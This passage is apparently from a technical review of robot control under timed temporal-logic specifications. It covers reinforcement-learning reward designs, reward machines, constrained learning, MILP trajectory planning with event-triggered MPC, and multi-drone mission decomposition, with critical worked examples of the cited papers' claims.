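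The printed formula, G F[5,10] a ∧ G F[15,20] b, is different. Under the paper's semantics, "always" restarts the window at every step, so every six consecutive steps must include a visit to a from step 5 onwards, and a visit to b from step 15 onwards. The robot would have to keep moving between the two forever. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. Whatever the robot tries, each step therefore has at least a 0.1 chance of bringing it no closer to the cell it needs next, and it has at least a 0.1⁵ chance of missing each six-step window. Over an infinite run it misses some window with probability 1, so no policy has a positive probability of satisfying the printed formula. As in Lin's case, the automaton expresses the intended task better than the formula does.

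### Reward, hidden position and results

In the simulations, the robot receives a reward of 100 when a visit within its time window takes the automaton to an accepting state, and no reward once the automaton has failed. The formal definition, read literally, would also reward the robot for every step it waits, because the initial state is itself accepting.

One version of the 5 × 5 experiment adds a penalty of 5 per move. Wang and colleagues say that this penalty does not interfere with the timing constraints, and the robot still makes both visits in their small grid, but in general it can interfere. If a task takes 12 moves and succeeds half the time, the expected reward is 50 and the total penalty is 60, so the best policy is not to move.

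In the other two experiments, the robot cannot observe its position directly. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot receives observations that depend probabilistically on the state. On a 10 × 10 grid, the robot observes the correct cell with probability 0.9 and a neighbouring one otherwise. The learner replaces the Q-table with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step and uses it to estimate the value of each action. The network also receives the true automaton state, which helps substantially because a change from "waiting for a" to "waiting for b" shows that the robot is on a. To track the automaton state this accurately, a real robot would need an error-free detector for the marked places, even while it is unsure of its position everywhere else.

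The trained robot on the 10 × 10 grid succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials with windows of 10 to 15 and 25 to 30 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all runs of the learned policy satisfy the specification "by construction". The construction ensures that the automaton records violations correctly, but a robot that slips can still arrive late.

The paper shows example routes but no success rates for the 5 × 5 grid and for a third test, in which a robot fetches documents from an office printer room. The office task has no deadlines either, since the robot only has to visit the printer at step 5 or later and deliver the documents at step 10 or later. None of the three experiments compares the approach with another method, so they show that it can work but not that it works better than a simpler one.

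### Which rewards rank policies by satisfaction

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) proves that a closely related reward design leads to the right policy. The agent receives a fixed reward d once, on entering the accepting state, and episodes are finite and undiscounted. An episode's total reward is then d if the run satisfies the task and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected reward is d times its probability of success, and a policy with a higher value is more likely to satisfy the task. The preference for short but unreliable routes disappears because a late success earns the same reward as an early one.

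These automata have no clock. They encode a deadline of τ steps as a chain of τ states, one for each step, plus an accepting and a rejecting state. For "reach the corner within 15 steps" on a 6 × 6 grid, this gives 36 × 17 = 612 combinations of grid cell and automaton state. A clock would enlarge the state space by the same amount, so the two approaches differ only in notation.

A single reward at the end of an episode gives an untrained agent little to learn from, so Balakrishnan and colleagues add a bonus for approaching the goal. The bonus equals the drop in a potential Φ that estimates the remaining distance through the automaton. Over an episode, the bonuses sum to Φ at the start minus Φ at the end. Φ at the start is the same for every policy, so if Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The paper relies on this well-known result, but its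 definition sets Φ to zero only at accepting states. Suppose the reward for success is 10, one policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends 8 units from the goal, and another succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends 1 unit away. Apart from the common starting term, their values are 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the learner picks the less reliable policy. Setting Φ to zero at the end of failed episodes too would restore the guarantee. In the 6 × 6 test, the shaped reward reached a success probability of 1 sooner than the other rewards did.

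Robustness is an alternative that does not require an automaton. It is positive for runs that satisfy the specification and negative for runs that violate it, but averaging it lets large margins in good runs offset violations in bad ones. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from every wall for 20 steps and can choose between two routes.

| Route | Good runs | Bad runs | Expected robustness | Probability of satisfaction |
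|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 98%, margin +0.2 m | 2%, margin −0.3 m | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Open yard with a narrow gate | 70%, margin +5 m | 30%, margin −0.5 m | 3.35 | 0.70 |

A learner that maximises expected robustness flies through the yard, even though that route violates the requirement 15 times as often. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) give this problem as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction and using average robustness only to evaluate the result. Capping the positive margins would reverse the ranking of the routes in this example, but one deep violation could still count for more than many shallow ones.

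Robustness is also awkward to learn from because it depends on the whole run, and a reward given at the last step doesn't identify which action was responsible for it.

### Fixing the times first

Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) trace the difficulty to the times that a formula leaves open. For example, F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires the robot to reach both A and B within 160 steps, but doesn't specify when to reach each one or which comes first. Choosing times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, turns the task into a sequence of timed subgoals, so the robot can earn a reward for approaching the next one. Their method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), learns both to choose these times and to meet them.

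The method rewrites an STL formula as places to reach at a certain time, places to stay in for an interval, and regions to avoid. Times from nested windows are added together, so F[0,50] (A ∧ F[10,20] B) becomes "be at A at τ" and "be at B at τ + τ′", with τ between 0 and 50 and τ′ between 10 and 20. The policy is a neural network whose inputs are the chosen times, the robot's state, the step number, the number of subgoals achieved and flags for any avoidance rule already broken. The reward is 20 for each subgoal achieved and another 20 for finishing with no rule broken. Smaller terms reward closeness to the current subgoal and penalize broken rules, and the robustness of the run is added at the end.

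TGPO chooses the times using the critic, a second network that predicts the total reward for a given start and schedule. A random walk through possible schedules tends to move towards those with higher predictions. These predictions are poor early in training, so half of the schedules are random, 40 per cent come from the walk and 10 per cent come from a store of the best so far. On the simplest robot, schedules from the walk alone gave a success rate of 54 per cent, random schedules 80 per cent and the mixture 89 per cent.

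Meng and colleagues also tested different rewards and policy inputs on ten tasks with that robot, a point moving in a plane.

| Information added to the robot's state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, broken rules | 46.85% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, broken rules, distance | 84.59% |
| Time only | Robustness, broken rules, distance | 47.51% |
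| None | Robustness, broken rules, distance | 11.43% |
| Everything | All terms | 88.99% |

Removing either the distance term or the memory lowers the success rate to around half, so the two matter about equally. These robots have no random disturbances, so the wrong-objective problem from the drone example can hardly explain the 11.73 per cent in the top row. Robustness fails here mainly because it gives the learner too little guidance.

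The main comparison used ten tasks for each of five robots: the point robot, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant" with a 29-dimensional state. The baselines were a recurrent network trained on robustness, two methods that optimise the policy for robustness more directly, and two learners with added memory, τ-MDP, which stores a stretch of past states, and F-MDP, which stores flags. TGPO succeeded in 87.53 per cent of cases on the point robot, against 84.11 per cent for τ-MDP. The gap was much wider on the harder robots. TGPO reached 86.46 per cent on the quadrotor and 61.57 per cent on the ant, where most baselines stayed below 10 per cent. The test favoured the baselines, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the best, while TGPO chose one schedule and ran it once.

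These percentages count starting states and tasks, not repeated runs in a random world, so they can't be compared with the 90 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues. A robot that commits to a schedule before it moves may do worse when it slips. For a stay, the flags check only that the robot is in the region at the first and last step, so a robot that leaves in between still earns the reward of 20, although the final evaluation uses the full formula. Meng and colleagues state that their method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy. They tested at most five time variables and left out "or" and requirements of the form G F. The method also can't handle a rule such as "after every visit to a, visit b within 5 steps", because the number of appointments depends on what the robot does.

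### Reward machines that keep a list of obligations

Bozkurt and colleagues handle such rules by keeping a list of clocks and automaton states. They use a reward machine, an automaton that follows the run and issues the rewards, and build it from an alternating timed automaton, which can split into several copies that must all accept. For example, their requirement G(target → F[0,30] centre) means "whenever you are in a target region, return to the centre within 30 steps". On a visit to a target, one copy monitors for later visits while another starts a clock at zero and checks for the return. The policy receives the list as part of its input, so the reward depends only on that input. The memory therefore grows with the number of obligations, up to the list's fixed capacity, which was 50 entries in the experiments.

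The copies share the reward. The machine starts with a weight of 1, and each split divides the parent's weight equally between two copies. At every step the robot earns r times the total weight of the copies in accepting states. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere, so that waiting reduces later rewards only slightly. Comparisons can be soft. In one example, a position exactly on the boundary counts as 0.5 inside and a position 0.1 units within it counts as 0.6 inside, which rewards the robot for leaving a margin.

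The paper proves that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, but a robot that must first travel to a target starts in a non-accepting state. If it needs 50 steps to get there, its return is at most (1 − r²)⁵⁰, which is 0.61 for r = 0.1 and 0.995 for r = 0.01. The proposition therefore applies to requirements such as "never leave the safe zone", but not to the reaching tasks in the paper's experiments.

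When returns are below 1, a higher return doesn't always mean a higher probability of satisfying the requirement. A robot that comes back late from its first target visit has permanently violated the requirement, but half of the weight stays with the copy that tracks later visits. If the robot never visits a target again, it keeps earning half the reward, so its return is about 0.5 even though its probability of satisfaction is 0. Another policy might meet every deadline in 40 per cent of runs and miss many in the rest. Its return would be about 0.4, so the learner would prefer the policy that always fails. Successive halving also leaves the tenth obligation with only 1/1,024 of the total weight.

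Neither weakness prevented good results in the reported tests. The five simulated environments range from a pole balanced on a cart to a dexterous robot hand. In each, one horizontal position x had to exceed 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6, and a harder version added the 30-step return to the centre. The baselines received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, or used a recurrent network, and learned from robustness. On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines in every environment except the Fetch robot arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines dropped sharply, while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. The paper reports these rates only as curves, smoothed with a filter that takes local maxima, which makes them look better than the raw measurements. The comparison doesn't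 include TGPO, and it can't show whether memory or reward explains the gap, because the baselines differ from the reward machine in both.

Formulas can also play a smaller part, triggering the transitions of a reward machine written by hand. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) does this with STL monitors. In its cart-pole task, the cart must visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. Some learners stayed on the left for good because they already earned a modest reward there. After the paper added a formula for being stuck, F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0), which ends the episode when it becomes true, all ten training runs learned the full task. In a 12 × 12 grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the machine raised the mean reward from 0.20 to 0.98. The 0.20 and its reported spread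 are what one successful training run out of five would give. A handwritten machine gives the designer a readable description of the task, but no proof that the highest reward means the highest chance of satisfying a formula.

### Minimising cost with a floor on satisfaction

Sometimes the highest possible probability is not what the user wants. A delivery robot may have to meet its deadline in 90 per cent of runs and otherwise save its battery. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, state this as a constrained problem:

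minimise the expected total cost, subject to P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ p

One method allows STL formulas with two layers of time operators and replaces the history with countdowns. For F[0,2] A, the countdown is set to 3 whenever the robot is at A and then drops by one per step, so a positive value means that the robot was at A within the last three steps. A separate flag records the verdict for the outer operator. A 4 × 4 grid with two four-valued countdowns and a three-valued flag has 16 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 states. The policy has a separate rule for each of the 16 steps, so the state doesn't include the outer deadline, and the full table has 768 × 16 = 12,288 rows.

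The method adds a penalty with weight λ for falling short of the required success probability p, and minimises cost + λ · (p − P). For a fixed λ this is an ordinary learning problem that Q-learning can solve. After each round, λ goes up if the policy's success probability was below p and down if it was above. Suppose p is 0.5, and there are two routes. The first has cost 4 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the second has cost 8 and succeeds with probability 0.9. The learner takes the first route when λ is below 8 and the second when it is above, so the policies keep switching between the two and none of them is optimal. The best solution takes the first route in 80 per cent of runs, which gives a success probability of exactly 0.5 at an average cost of 4.8. The algorithm therefore averages how often the policies from all rounds visit each state and action, and builds one randomised policy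 from the averages.

Kalagarla and colleagues prove that this final policy comes as close as desired to the optimal cost and to the required probability. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the constraint, that in every round the learner finds a policy within a known error of the best one for the current Lagrange multiplier, that the estimated visit frequencies are accurate, and that the multiplier has an upper limit B. The bound on how far the policy can fall short of the required probability includes the term 2C(H + 1)/B, where C is the highest cost of a step and H is the horizon. In their 6 × 6 example, with C = 2 and H = 9, this term is 40/B, so bringing it below 0.01 requires B to be above 4,000. However, a large B magnifies the effect of estimation errors on the cost bound.

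The measured results are much better than the worst case these terms describe. For required probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the learned policies satisfied the formula in 0.501, 0.897 and 0.702 of 10,000 runs, at costs within 7 per cent of the optimum. The shortfall at 0.9 is within sampling error, and the theorem also allows a small shortfall.

### After convergence and before it

These proofs all concern a policy that training has already found. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that the best policy under their unshaped reward has the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification, though that probability may be low if the deadline is tight. Kalagarla and colleagues come closer to a guarantee for a learned policy, but they assume that the learner converges in each round. Tabular Q-learning satisfies this assumption in the limit of infinitely many visits to each state-action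 pair. The deep networks in the other methods have no comparable theorem, so the only evidence for those methods is their success rate in tests.

The same theorems do not bound violations during training. An agent learns the consequences of failure only by failing, and it must keep exploring. If it acts randomly in one step out of ten, 88 per cent of its 20-step episodes contain at least one random action, even when its table is already perfect. Training runs are also long. TGPO uses 512 parallel simulations for 1,000 to 4,000 rounds, or at least half a million episodes if each simulation completes one per round. In a simulator these failures only use up computing time, but they would destroy a real drone.

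Even the constrained method does not enforce its constraint during training. In the two-route example, about four out of five rounds produce a policy that succeeds with probability 0.4, below the required 0.5, and only the average over all rounds meets the requirement. To meet a required probability in every training episode, a learner needs to start with some knowledge of how the robot moves.

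## A planned trajectory corrected by event-triggered predictive control

A robot doesn't have to learn a timed task if engineers can already describe its motion with equations. Lin and Baras take this approach in their motion planning paper, which also forms a chapter of Lin's thesis. Their method uses a model and two optimisation problems, with no reward or training episodes. Before setting off, the robot solves a large problem to find a complete trajectory that satisfies an STL formula. On the way, it solves a much smaller MPC problem, but only when a forecast shows that the task is at risk of failing. Engineers call this event-triggered control.

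The model is a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control input. Along each axis, with position p, velocity v, acceleration u and step length Δt, the robot moves as follows:

p(k+1) = p(k) + Δt · v(k) + ½ Δt² · u(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + Δt · u(k)

There is no friction, so a robot keeps any small unwanted velocity until something corrects it. Both equations are linear. If the formula can also be turned into linear constraints, the whole task becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

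### Writing a timed formula as linear constraints

A region with straight edges is an intersection of half-planes such as "x is at least 2" and "x is at most 3". For every half-plane and every step, the program has a binary variable z that is 1 exactly when the robot is on the required side. Two constraints tie z to the position, using a very large number M and a very small number ε. For the half-plane x ≥ 4 they are

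x ≥ 4 − M(1 − z) and x ≤ 4 − ε + M z

If z is 1, the left constraint forces x to be at least 4, while the right one allows any position on the map because M is so large. If z is 0, the right constraint forces x to be below 4, and the left one allows any position.

Logical operators then become sums and inequalities. In the table, p is a variable that equals 1 when its part of the formula holds, and P is the value of the whole formula at step t.

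| Formula | Linear constraints |
|---|---|
| not p | P = 1 − p |
| p₁ and … and pₘ | P ≤ each pᵢ; P ≥ (sum of the pᵢ) − (m − 1) |
| p₁ or … or pₘ | P ≥ each pᵢ; P ≤ sum of the pᵢ |
| F[a,b] p | P ≥ p at each step from t + a to t + b; P ≤ their sum |
| G[a,b] p | P ≤ p at each step from t + a to t + b; P ≥ their sum − (b − a) |

The program encodes "eventually" as an "or" over the steps of its window and "always" as an "and" over them. For "φ until ψ", it adds one helper variable for each step j in the window. The helper is an "and" that equals 1 when ψ holds at j and φ holds at every step before j. The until formula is the "or" of these helpers. A final constraint sets P = 1 for the complete formula at step 0.

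Take the vehicle that had to be past the 4-metre mark at some step from 2 to 4 and short of 7 metres throughout. Let z₂, z₃ and z₄ be the variables for x ≥ 4 at those three steps. The "eventually" part reduces to z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1, and the "always" part to x ≤ 7 at each of the five steps. The positions 0, 2, 3, 5, 4 give z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 and z₄ = 1, so the sum is 2 and the trajectory is allowed. If the vehicle waits two steps first, its positions are 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, all three variables are 0, and the constraint fails. (The encoding counts a position exactly on the boundary as past the mark.)

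The solver has to choose a step at which to satisfy the "eventually" part of this example, but it has nothing to decide for the "always" part. Obstacles add many more choices, because at every step the solver must choose a side of each rectangle for the robot to stay on. The robot is inside a rectangle when all four of the rectangle's half-plane variables are 1, so "never enter it" means that they add up to at most 3 at every step. One rectangular obstacle over a 42-second mission with one-second steps needs 4 × 43 = 172 binary variables.

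Problems of this kind are NP-hard (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). Solvers still often find the best solution in reasonable time by branch and bound, which fixes the binary variables one at a time and discards groups of combinations that cannot beat the best solution found so far. The number of binary variables increases with larger formulas, longer trajectories and finer time steps.

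Coarse time steps require less computation but are less safe, because the constraints apply only at the sampled moments and the robot may cut an obstacle's corner between them. A designer can prevent this by enlarging every obstacle by half the distance the robot can travel in one step.

### Tolerances in the objective

Many trajectories usually satisfy the formula. Lin and Baras choose the one that maximises λ₁ · (time tolerance) + λ₂ · (space tolerance), where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. Space tolerance is the robustness value described earlier. For a square target with sides one unit long, it is at most 0.5, its value when the robot is at the centre.

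Robustness contains maxima and minima, which are not linear. Tumova and colleagues show the usual way to encode the maximum for "eventually" with linear constraints. The robustness ρ must be at least the margin at every step of the window, and additional binary variables, one per step, select a step at which ρ may not exceed the margin, so ρ equals the largest margin. Lin and Baras do not explain in detail how they encode robustness.

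Their time tolerance is new. For F[a,b] A, it adds up a weight for every step of the window that the robot spends in A:

time tolerance = Σ (from t = a to b) w(t) · Pₜ, with w(t) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(t − m)² / (2σ²))

Here Pₜ is 1 if the robot is in A at step t, m is the middle of the window, and the designer chooses the width σ. The weights are constants, so the sum is linear. It rewards the robot for staying in the target longer and for being there near the middle of the window. For "always", similar sums reward the robot for satisfying the condition some steps before the window opens and after it closes.

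Both the paper and the thesis omit the minus sign in the exponent. With σ = 3 and a window from 10 to 20, the formula as printed makes a step at either end worth four times as much as one in the middle. The stated aim is to favour the middle, so this is surely a misprint.

The sum does not measure how late the robot can be. If the robot is in A only at step 15 of that window, it can run 5 steps late, and the sum is 0.13. If it is there from step 14 to 16, it can run 6 steps late, only one more, but the sum almost triples to 0.38.

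Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, maximise time robustness in the stricter sense, using integer variables to count how many steps each condition keeps its truth value. They cover every STL operator, whereas Lin and Baras define time tolerance only for "eventually" and "always". In one example, an aircraft must stay above 20 units of altitude from step 20 to 30 and below 10 from step 60 to 70, and the best plan still works if the aircraft runs 23 steps early. Under the stricter measure, however, a condition that must hold throughout the run has a time robustness of at most 0, because no steps remain after the end for it to hold in. Rodionova and colleagues therefore take speed and input limits out of the formula and impose them separately. The obstacle clauses in Lin and Baras's tasks would also have to be imposed separately under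 this measure.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

The solution of the MILP provides a reference trajectory and a list of stored inputs that would produce it. During the run, the robot repeats these operations at every step:

1. It measures its current state.
2. It uses the model to simulate the rest of the run from that state, applying the stored inputs.
3. It joins what has already happened to this forecast and computes the space and time tolerances of the result.
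4. If both are at or above their thresholds, it applies the stored input. Otherwise it solves the MPC problem and applies the first input of the solution.

Because this monitor has a model of the robot, it can warn of a missed visit long before the window closes. In one simulation, the forecast at second 8 already missed target C, whose window opens at second 32. A very small velocity error is enough to cause such a miss. If C is one unit wide and the reference passes through its centre 24 seconds after the forecast, an uncorrected sideways velocity of 0.021 units per second puts the robot outside C.

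The forecast assumes no further disturbance, so a good forecast is not a guarantee. While both tolerances stay above their thresholds, the robot replays its stored inputs without feedback, which lets the error grow.

### Two simulated missions

Lin and Baras tested the method on two tasks in a two-dimensional environment with obstacles. The MPC horizon was 10 steps, the space threshold 0.3 and the time threshold 4. The planner assumed perfect velocity information, but the simulated run added white noise to the velocity. All the figures are the same in the conference paper and the thesis.

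| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Required visits | A in 10–20 s, B in 21–31 s, C in 32–42 s | A in 10–20 s, C in 32–42 s |
| Obstacles | fewer | more |
| Linear constraints | 3,154 | 2,615 |
| Planning time | 10,123 s | 9,673 s |
| Time with MPC active | 4 s | 11 s |
| Forecast shown as a trigger | at 8 s, misses C | at 6 s, reaches C at the last step |

With the corrections, the robot completed both tasks. In another run of the first task with a smaller disturbance, it succeeded without turning MPC on.

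A space threshold of 0.3 means that, for a square target with sides of one unit, the forecast must come within 0.2 of the centre along both axes. The time threshold is harder to interpret because neither text gives its unit. With one-second steps and a σ of at least half a second, the weights in one "eventually" window add up to about 1, so a single visit could not reach the threshold of 4. The 4 may be a total over several parts of the formula, combined in a way Lin and Baras do not describe, or it may mean 4 seconds of permitted shift.

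Lin attributes the longer use of MPC in the second task to the greater risk of hitting an obstacle, but the trigger shown for that task was a late arrival at C. There is only one corrected run for each task, so the difference between 4 and 11 seconds may be due to the noise in those runs. Neither text gives the size of the noise, reports success rates over many runs or compares the method with an ordinary controller that steers back to the reference at every step.

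Planning took well over two and a half hours for each 42-second mission, which is acceptable for a robot that repeats the same task but not for one that gets a new task on the way. The number of constraints does not predict planning time well. Rodionova and colleagues solved a two-robot surveillance problem with 8,794 constraints in 49.69 seconds, though with a different solver and without obstacles. When they required a fixed time robustness instead of maximizing it, the same problem took 2.12 seconds for 5 steps and 1.02 seconds for 1 step. A planner whose plans only have to stay above two thresholds could save time in the same way.

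The encoding also affects solution time. In *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, Kurtz and Lin (2021; a different Lin) use more variables, but choose them so that dropping the 0-or-1 requirement leaves a problem close to the original. This helps branch and bound, and cut solution times by several orders of magnitude in their grid-world tests. Later work on drone missions reduces the computation by splitting the task.

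### What the correction leaves out

The offline plan satisfies the formula at every sampled step, provided that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts. Lin's thesis goes further and lists among its contributions an event-triggered controller "to ensure the specifications are not violated". The problem that this controller solves at step t, with horizon T and reference states Xᵣ, is

minimise Σ (from τ = t to t + T) (Xᵣ(τ) − X(τ))ᵀ Q (Xᵣ(τ) − X(τ))

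subject to X(τ+1) = f(X(τ), u(τ)) and X(t+T) = Xᵣ(t+T)

The matrix Q sets how much each kind of error counts. The only constraints are that the robot must follow the model and match the reference position and velocity at the end of the horizon. Both the thesis and the conference paper omit from this problem the acceleration limits and the formula, which the offline problem includes.

A correction can therefore cause a collision. Suppose the reference runs along the line y = 0 at 1 unit per second and passes below an obstacle that covers x from 10 to 20 and y from 1 to 2.5. The robot is at x = 9.5 and has drifted to y = 3, with no other error. If it carried on, it would pass safely above the obstacle but miss its next target, so the forecast triggers MPC. With one-second steps and equal weights on all errors, the optimal solution to the problem as printed begins with a sideways acceleration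 of −2. One second later the robot is at x = 10.5 and y = 2, inside the obstacle.

An acceleration limit alone would not prevent this. Rodionova and colleagues limit their aircraft's acceleration to 0.2 units per second squared, if one step is one second. Under that limit, the robot's fastest full return to the reference takes almost 8 seconds and puts it inside the obstacle from about second 2.2 to second 4.6. The problem must also include the obstacle as a constraint.

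Timed visits can fail in the same way. Even if the robot is back on the reference after 10 steps, the time window for a visit may have closed by then. The optimization problem as printed also does not ensure a return within 10 steps, because each new problem ends one step later than the last, which keeps moving the time of the robot's return.

The horizon also runs past the end of the plan. The plan ends at second 42 and each step lasts one second, so from second 33 onwards the reference has no state 10 steps ahead. This period covers almost the whole window for C, and Lin and Baras do not say what the controller does then. The horizon could shrink so that it always stops at the end of the task, as in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017).

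The event trigger saves hardly any computation. Lin and Baras criticize earlier STL controllers for having to solve a MILP at every step, but their own correction problem is far simpler. It has a quadratic objective and only linear equality constraints, so its solution is a fixed linear formula applied to the current error. A robot could evaluate that formula at every step with very little computation and stop the drift before it became dangerous.

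### How large an error the robot can remove

With acceleration limits in place, some errors are too large to correct within the horizon. Let a be the spare acceleration along one axis, that is, the robot's limit minus what the reference trajectory already uses. The robot has time T to remove a position error and must finish with the same velocity as the reference. The best it can do is to accelerate towards the reference for T/2 and brake for T/2. Its extra speed rises from 0 to aT/2 and falls back to 0, so the average is aT/4, and the largest error that it can remove is

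aT/4 · T = aT²/4

For a = 0.2 and T = 10 seconds, this limit is 5 units. If the reference already uses 0.15 of the 0.2 in the same directions as the correction, first to accelerate and then to brake, only 0.05 is left and the robot can remove 1.25 units. Shortening the time lowers the limit more than reducing the available acceleration by the same factor, because the limit depends on the square of T. With the full 0.2 available but only 5 seconds left before a window closes, the limit is also 1.25 units.

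A velocity v away from the reference lowers the limit further, to aT²/4 − vT/2 − v²/(4a). With a = 0.2, T = 10 and v = 0.4, the limit falls from 5 units to 2.8.

A robot that only had to reach the reference position, at any speed, could cover aT²/2, twice as far. But it would then pass the reference with an extra velocity of aT, or 2 units per second in the first example, and probably miss whatever comes next. The end condition in the MPC problem therefore constrains velocity as well as position.

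The problem as printed has a solution for any horizon of two or more steps, because it doesn't limit acceleration. Removing 8 units in 10 seconds takes an acceleration of at least 0.32. If the robot's motors can only reach 0.2, it won't follow the solution, and the controller can't detect in advance that the robot will miss the visit. If the problem included the motor limit, it would fail explicitly, and the robot could then look for another plan. The offline planner could also reserve some acceleration for corrections. As printed, it may use all of it, in which case a is 0 and no horizon is long enough.

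### What a proof would need

The requirement to end on the reference is a good basis for proving that the run satisfies the formula. Suppose first that there are no further disturbances. The binary variables in the offline solution record which side of each obstacle the robot is on at every step and when it is inside each target. If the MPC problem keeps those choices, the formula reduces to linear limits on the robot's position at each step. With these and the acceleration limits added, the problem is still a quadratic program without integers, which a computer can solve quickly. Any solution ends on the reference, where the stored inputs can take over, so the controller has recursive feasibility and the completed run satisfies the formula. Near the end of the plan, the horizon shrinks to the steps that remain.

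With fixed choices, the MPC problem would have no solution for the robot that drifted above the obstacle, because its plan goes below. MPC would have to start while the error is still small, either by running at every step or through a trigger that fires before the problem becomes unsolvable. A threshold of 0.3 on the tolerance does not ensure that the trigger fires in time.

Accounting for disturbances requires a bound on their size. Suppose that disturbances change the robot's velocity along an axis by at most 0.01 each second. If the robot applies its stored inputs without feedback, the position error can reach 0.45 after 10 seconds and 0.55 after 11. The edge of a one-unit-wide target is only 0.5 from its centre, so after 11 seconds even a plan aimed at the centre can't guarantee a hit. Sadraddini and Belta (2015) note the same effect in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*,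 where worst-case predictions over a long horizon become so cautious that no solution may remain.

With feedback, the robot can correct for disturbances as it moves. Suppose it measures its state exactly at every one-second step and subtracts 1 × (position error) + 1.5 × (velocity error) from the stored acceleration. This rule removes the effect of any single disturbance within two further steps, so the position error never exceeds 0.0025 and the correction never exceeds 0.02 in acceleration. If the planner keeps a margin of 0.0025 along both axes and uses at most 0.18 of the available 0.2, every run will satisfy the specification at the sampled steps, for every disturbance within the bound. The proof covers all of Lin and Baras's "eventually" and "always" clauses, but it does not apply to their simulations, where the noise has no stated bound. If that noise is Gaussian, no bound exists,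 and satisfaction can be guaranteed only with some probability. If the noise also affects the velocity measurement, the margins must cover that too.

A designer can also look for the largest disturbance that a task can withstand. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) compute the size of this disturbance and the feedback rule that tolerates it. Their exact result applies to linear systems and to tasks that prescribe one convex region with straight edges for each step. Lin and Baras's formula takes this form once the binary choices are fixed. The exact result does not allow for acceleration limits. To include them, Ait Si and colleagues sample disturbances at random, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

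A robot that must be able to change its route can't keep the binary choices fixed. Sadraddini and Belta keep the whole STL formula in the problem at every step, including the parts that depend on the past, and require it to hold for every disturbance in a known bounded set. They prove that the run satisfies the formula if the problem has a solution at every step, but they don't prove that a solution always exists. When there is none, their controller relaxes the conditions by the smallest possible amount and allows a violation. Because the binary choices are not fixed, the controller must also solve a MILP at every step, which Lin and Baras wanted to avoid.

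*Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses two controllers for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Robust MPC drives the robot to its target while keeping it clear of obstacles, and a local controller then holds it there. The objective function that MPC minimises also serves as a certificate that the robot will reach the target. The tasks are in LTL, which has no deadlines, so applying the design to "C between 32 and 42 seconds" would also require a proof that the robot arrives before the window closes.

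## Drone missions split into timed sub-tasks

Lin and Baras plan a whole mission as one mixed-integer program, which is slow to solve. *Assured Autonomy in Multiagent Systems with Safe Learning* (Fiaz, 2022), a later doctoral thesis from the same University of Maryland group, splits the mission into short sub-tasks and solves a small program for each. The specifications are in MTL, and the robots are quadrotors. Fiaz then adds monitors and event-triggered MPC, and tests the combination on up to sixteen drones at once.

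### One flight mode for each sub-task

In the opening example, two drones carry out a rescue in a space of 10 × 10 × 3 metres. They take off, fly to a waiting area C, pass one at a time through a narrow window, pick up one object each and carry it to safety.

A quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways, which makes its equations of motion nonlinear, but a MILP needs linear ones. Fiaz therefore uses a separate linear approximation for each of five flight modes: Take off, Hover, Steer, Grasp and Land. The sub-tasks are chosen so that each needs only one mode, and therefore one set of equations. The table gives the plan for one drone. A′ is the area A at a different height, "obj" is the object's location, H is the safe area, and "drone2" means being too close to the other drone.

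| Sub-task | Formula | Mode | Planning time | Steps flown (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise above A | G A ∧ F[0,5] A′ | Take off | 2.7 s | 2 (5) |
| Fly to C | F[0,5] C ∧ G ¬wall ∧ G ¬drone2 | Steer | 6.3 s | 4 (5) |
| Fly to the object | F[0,10] obj ∧ G ¬wall ∧ G ¬drone2 | Steer | 10.3 s | 7 (10) |
| Pick it up | G obj ∧ F[0,10] obj′ | Grasp | 3.0 s | 3 (10) |
| Carry it to H | F[0,10] H ∧ G ¬wall ∧ G ¬drone2 | Steer | 5.7 s | 6 (10) |
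| Land | G H | Land | 2.5 s | 2 (5) |

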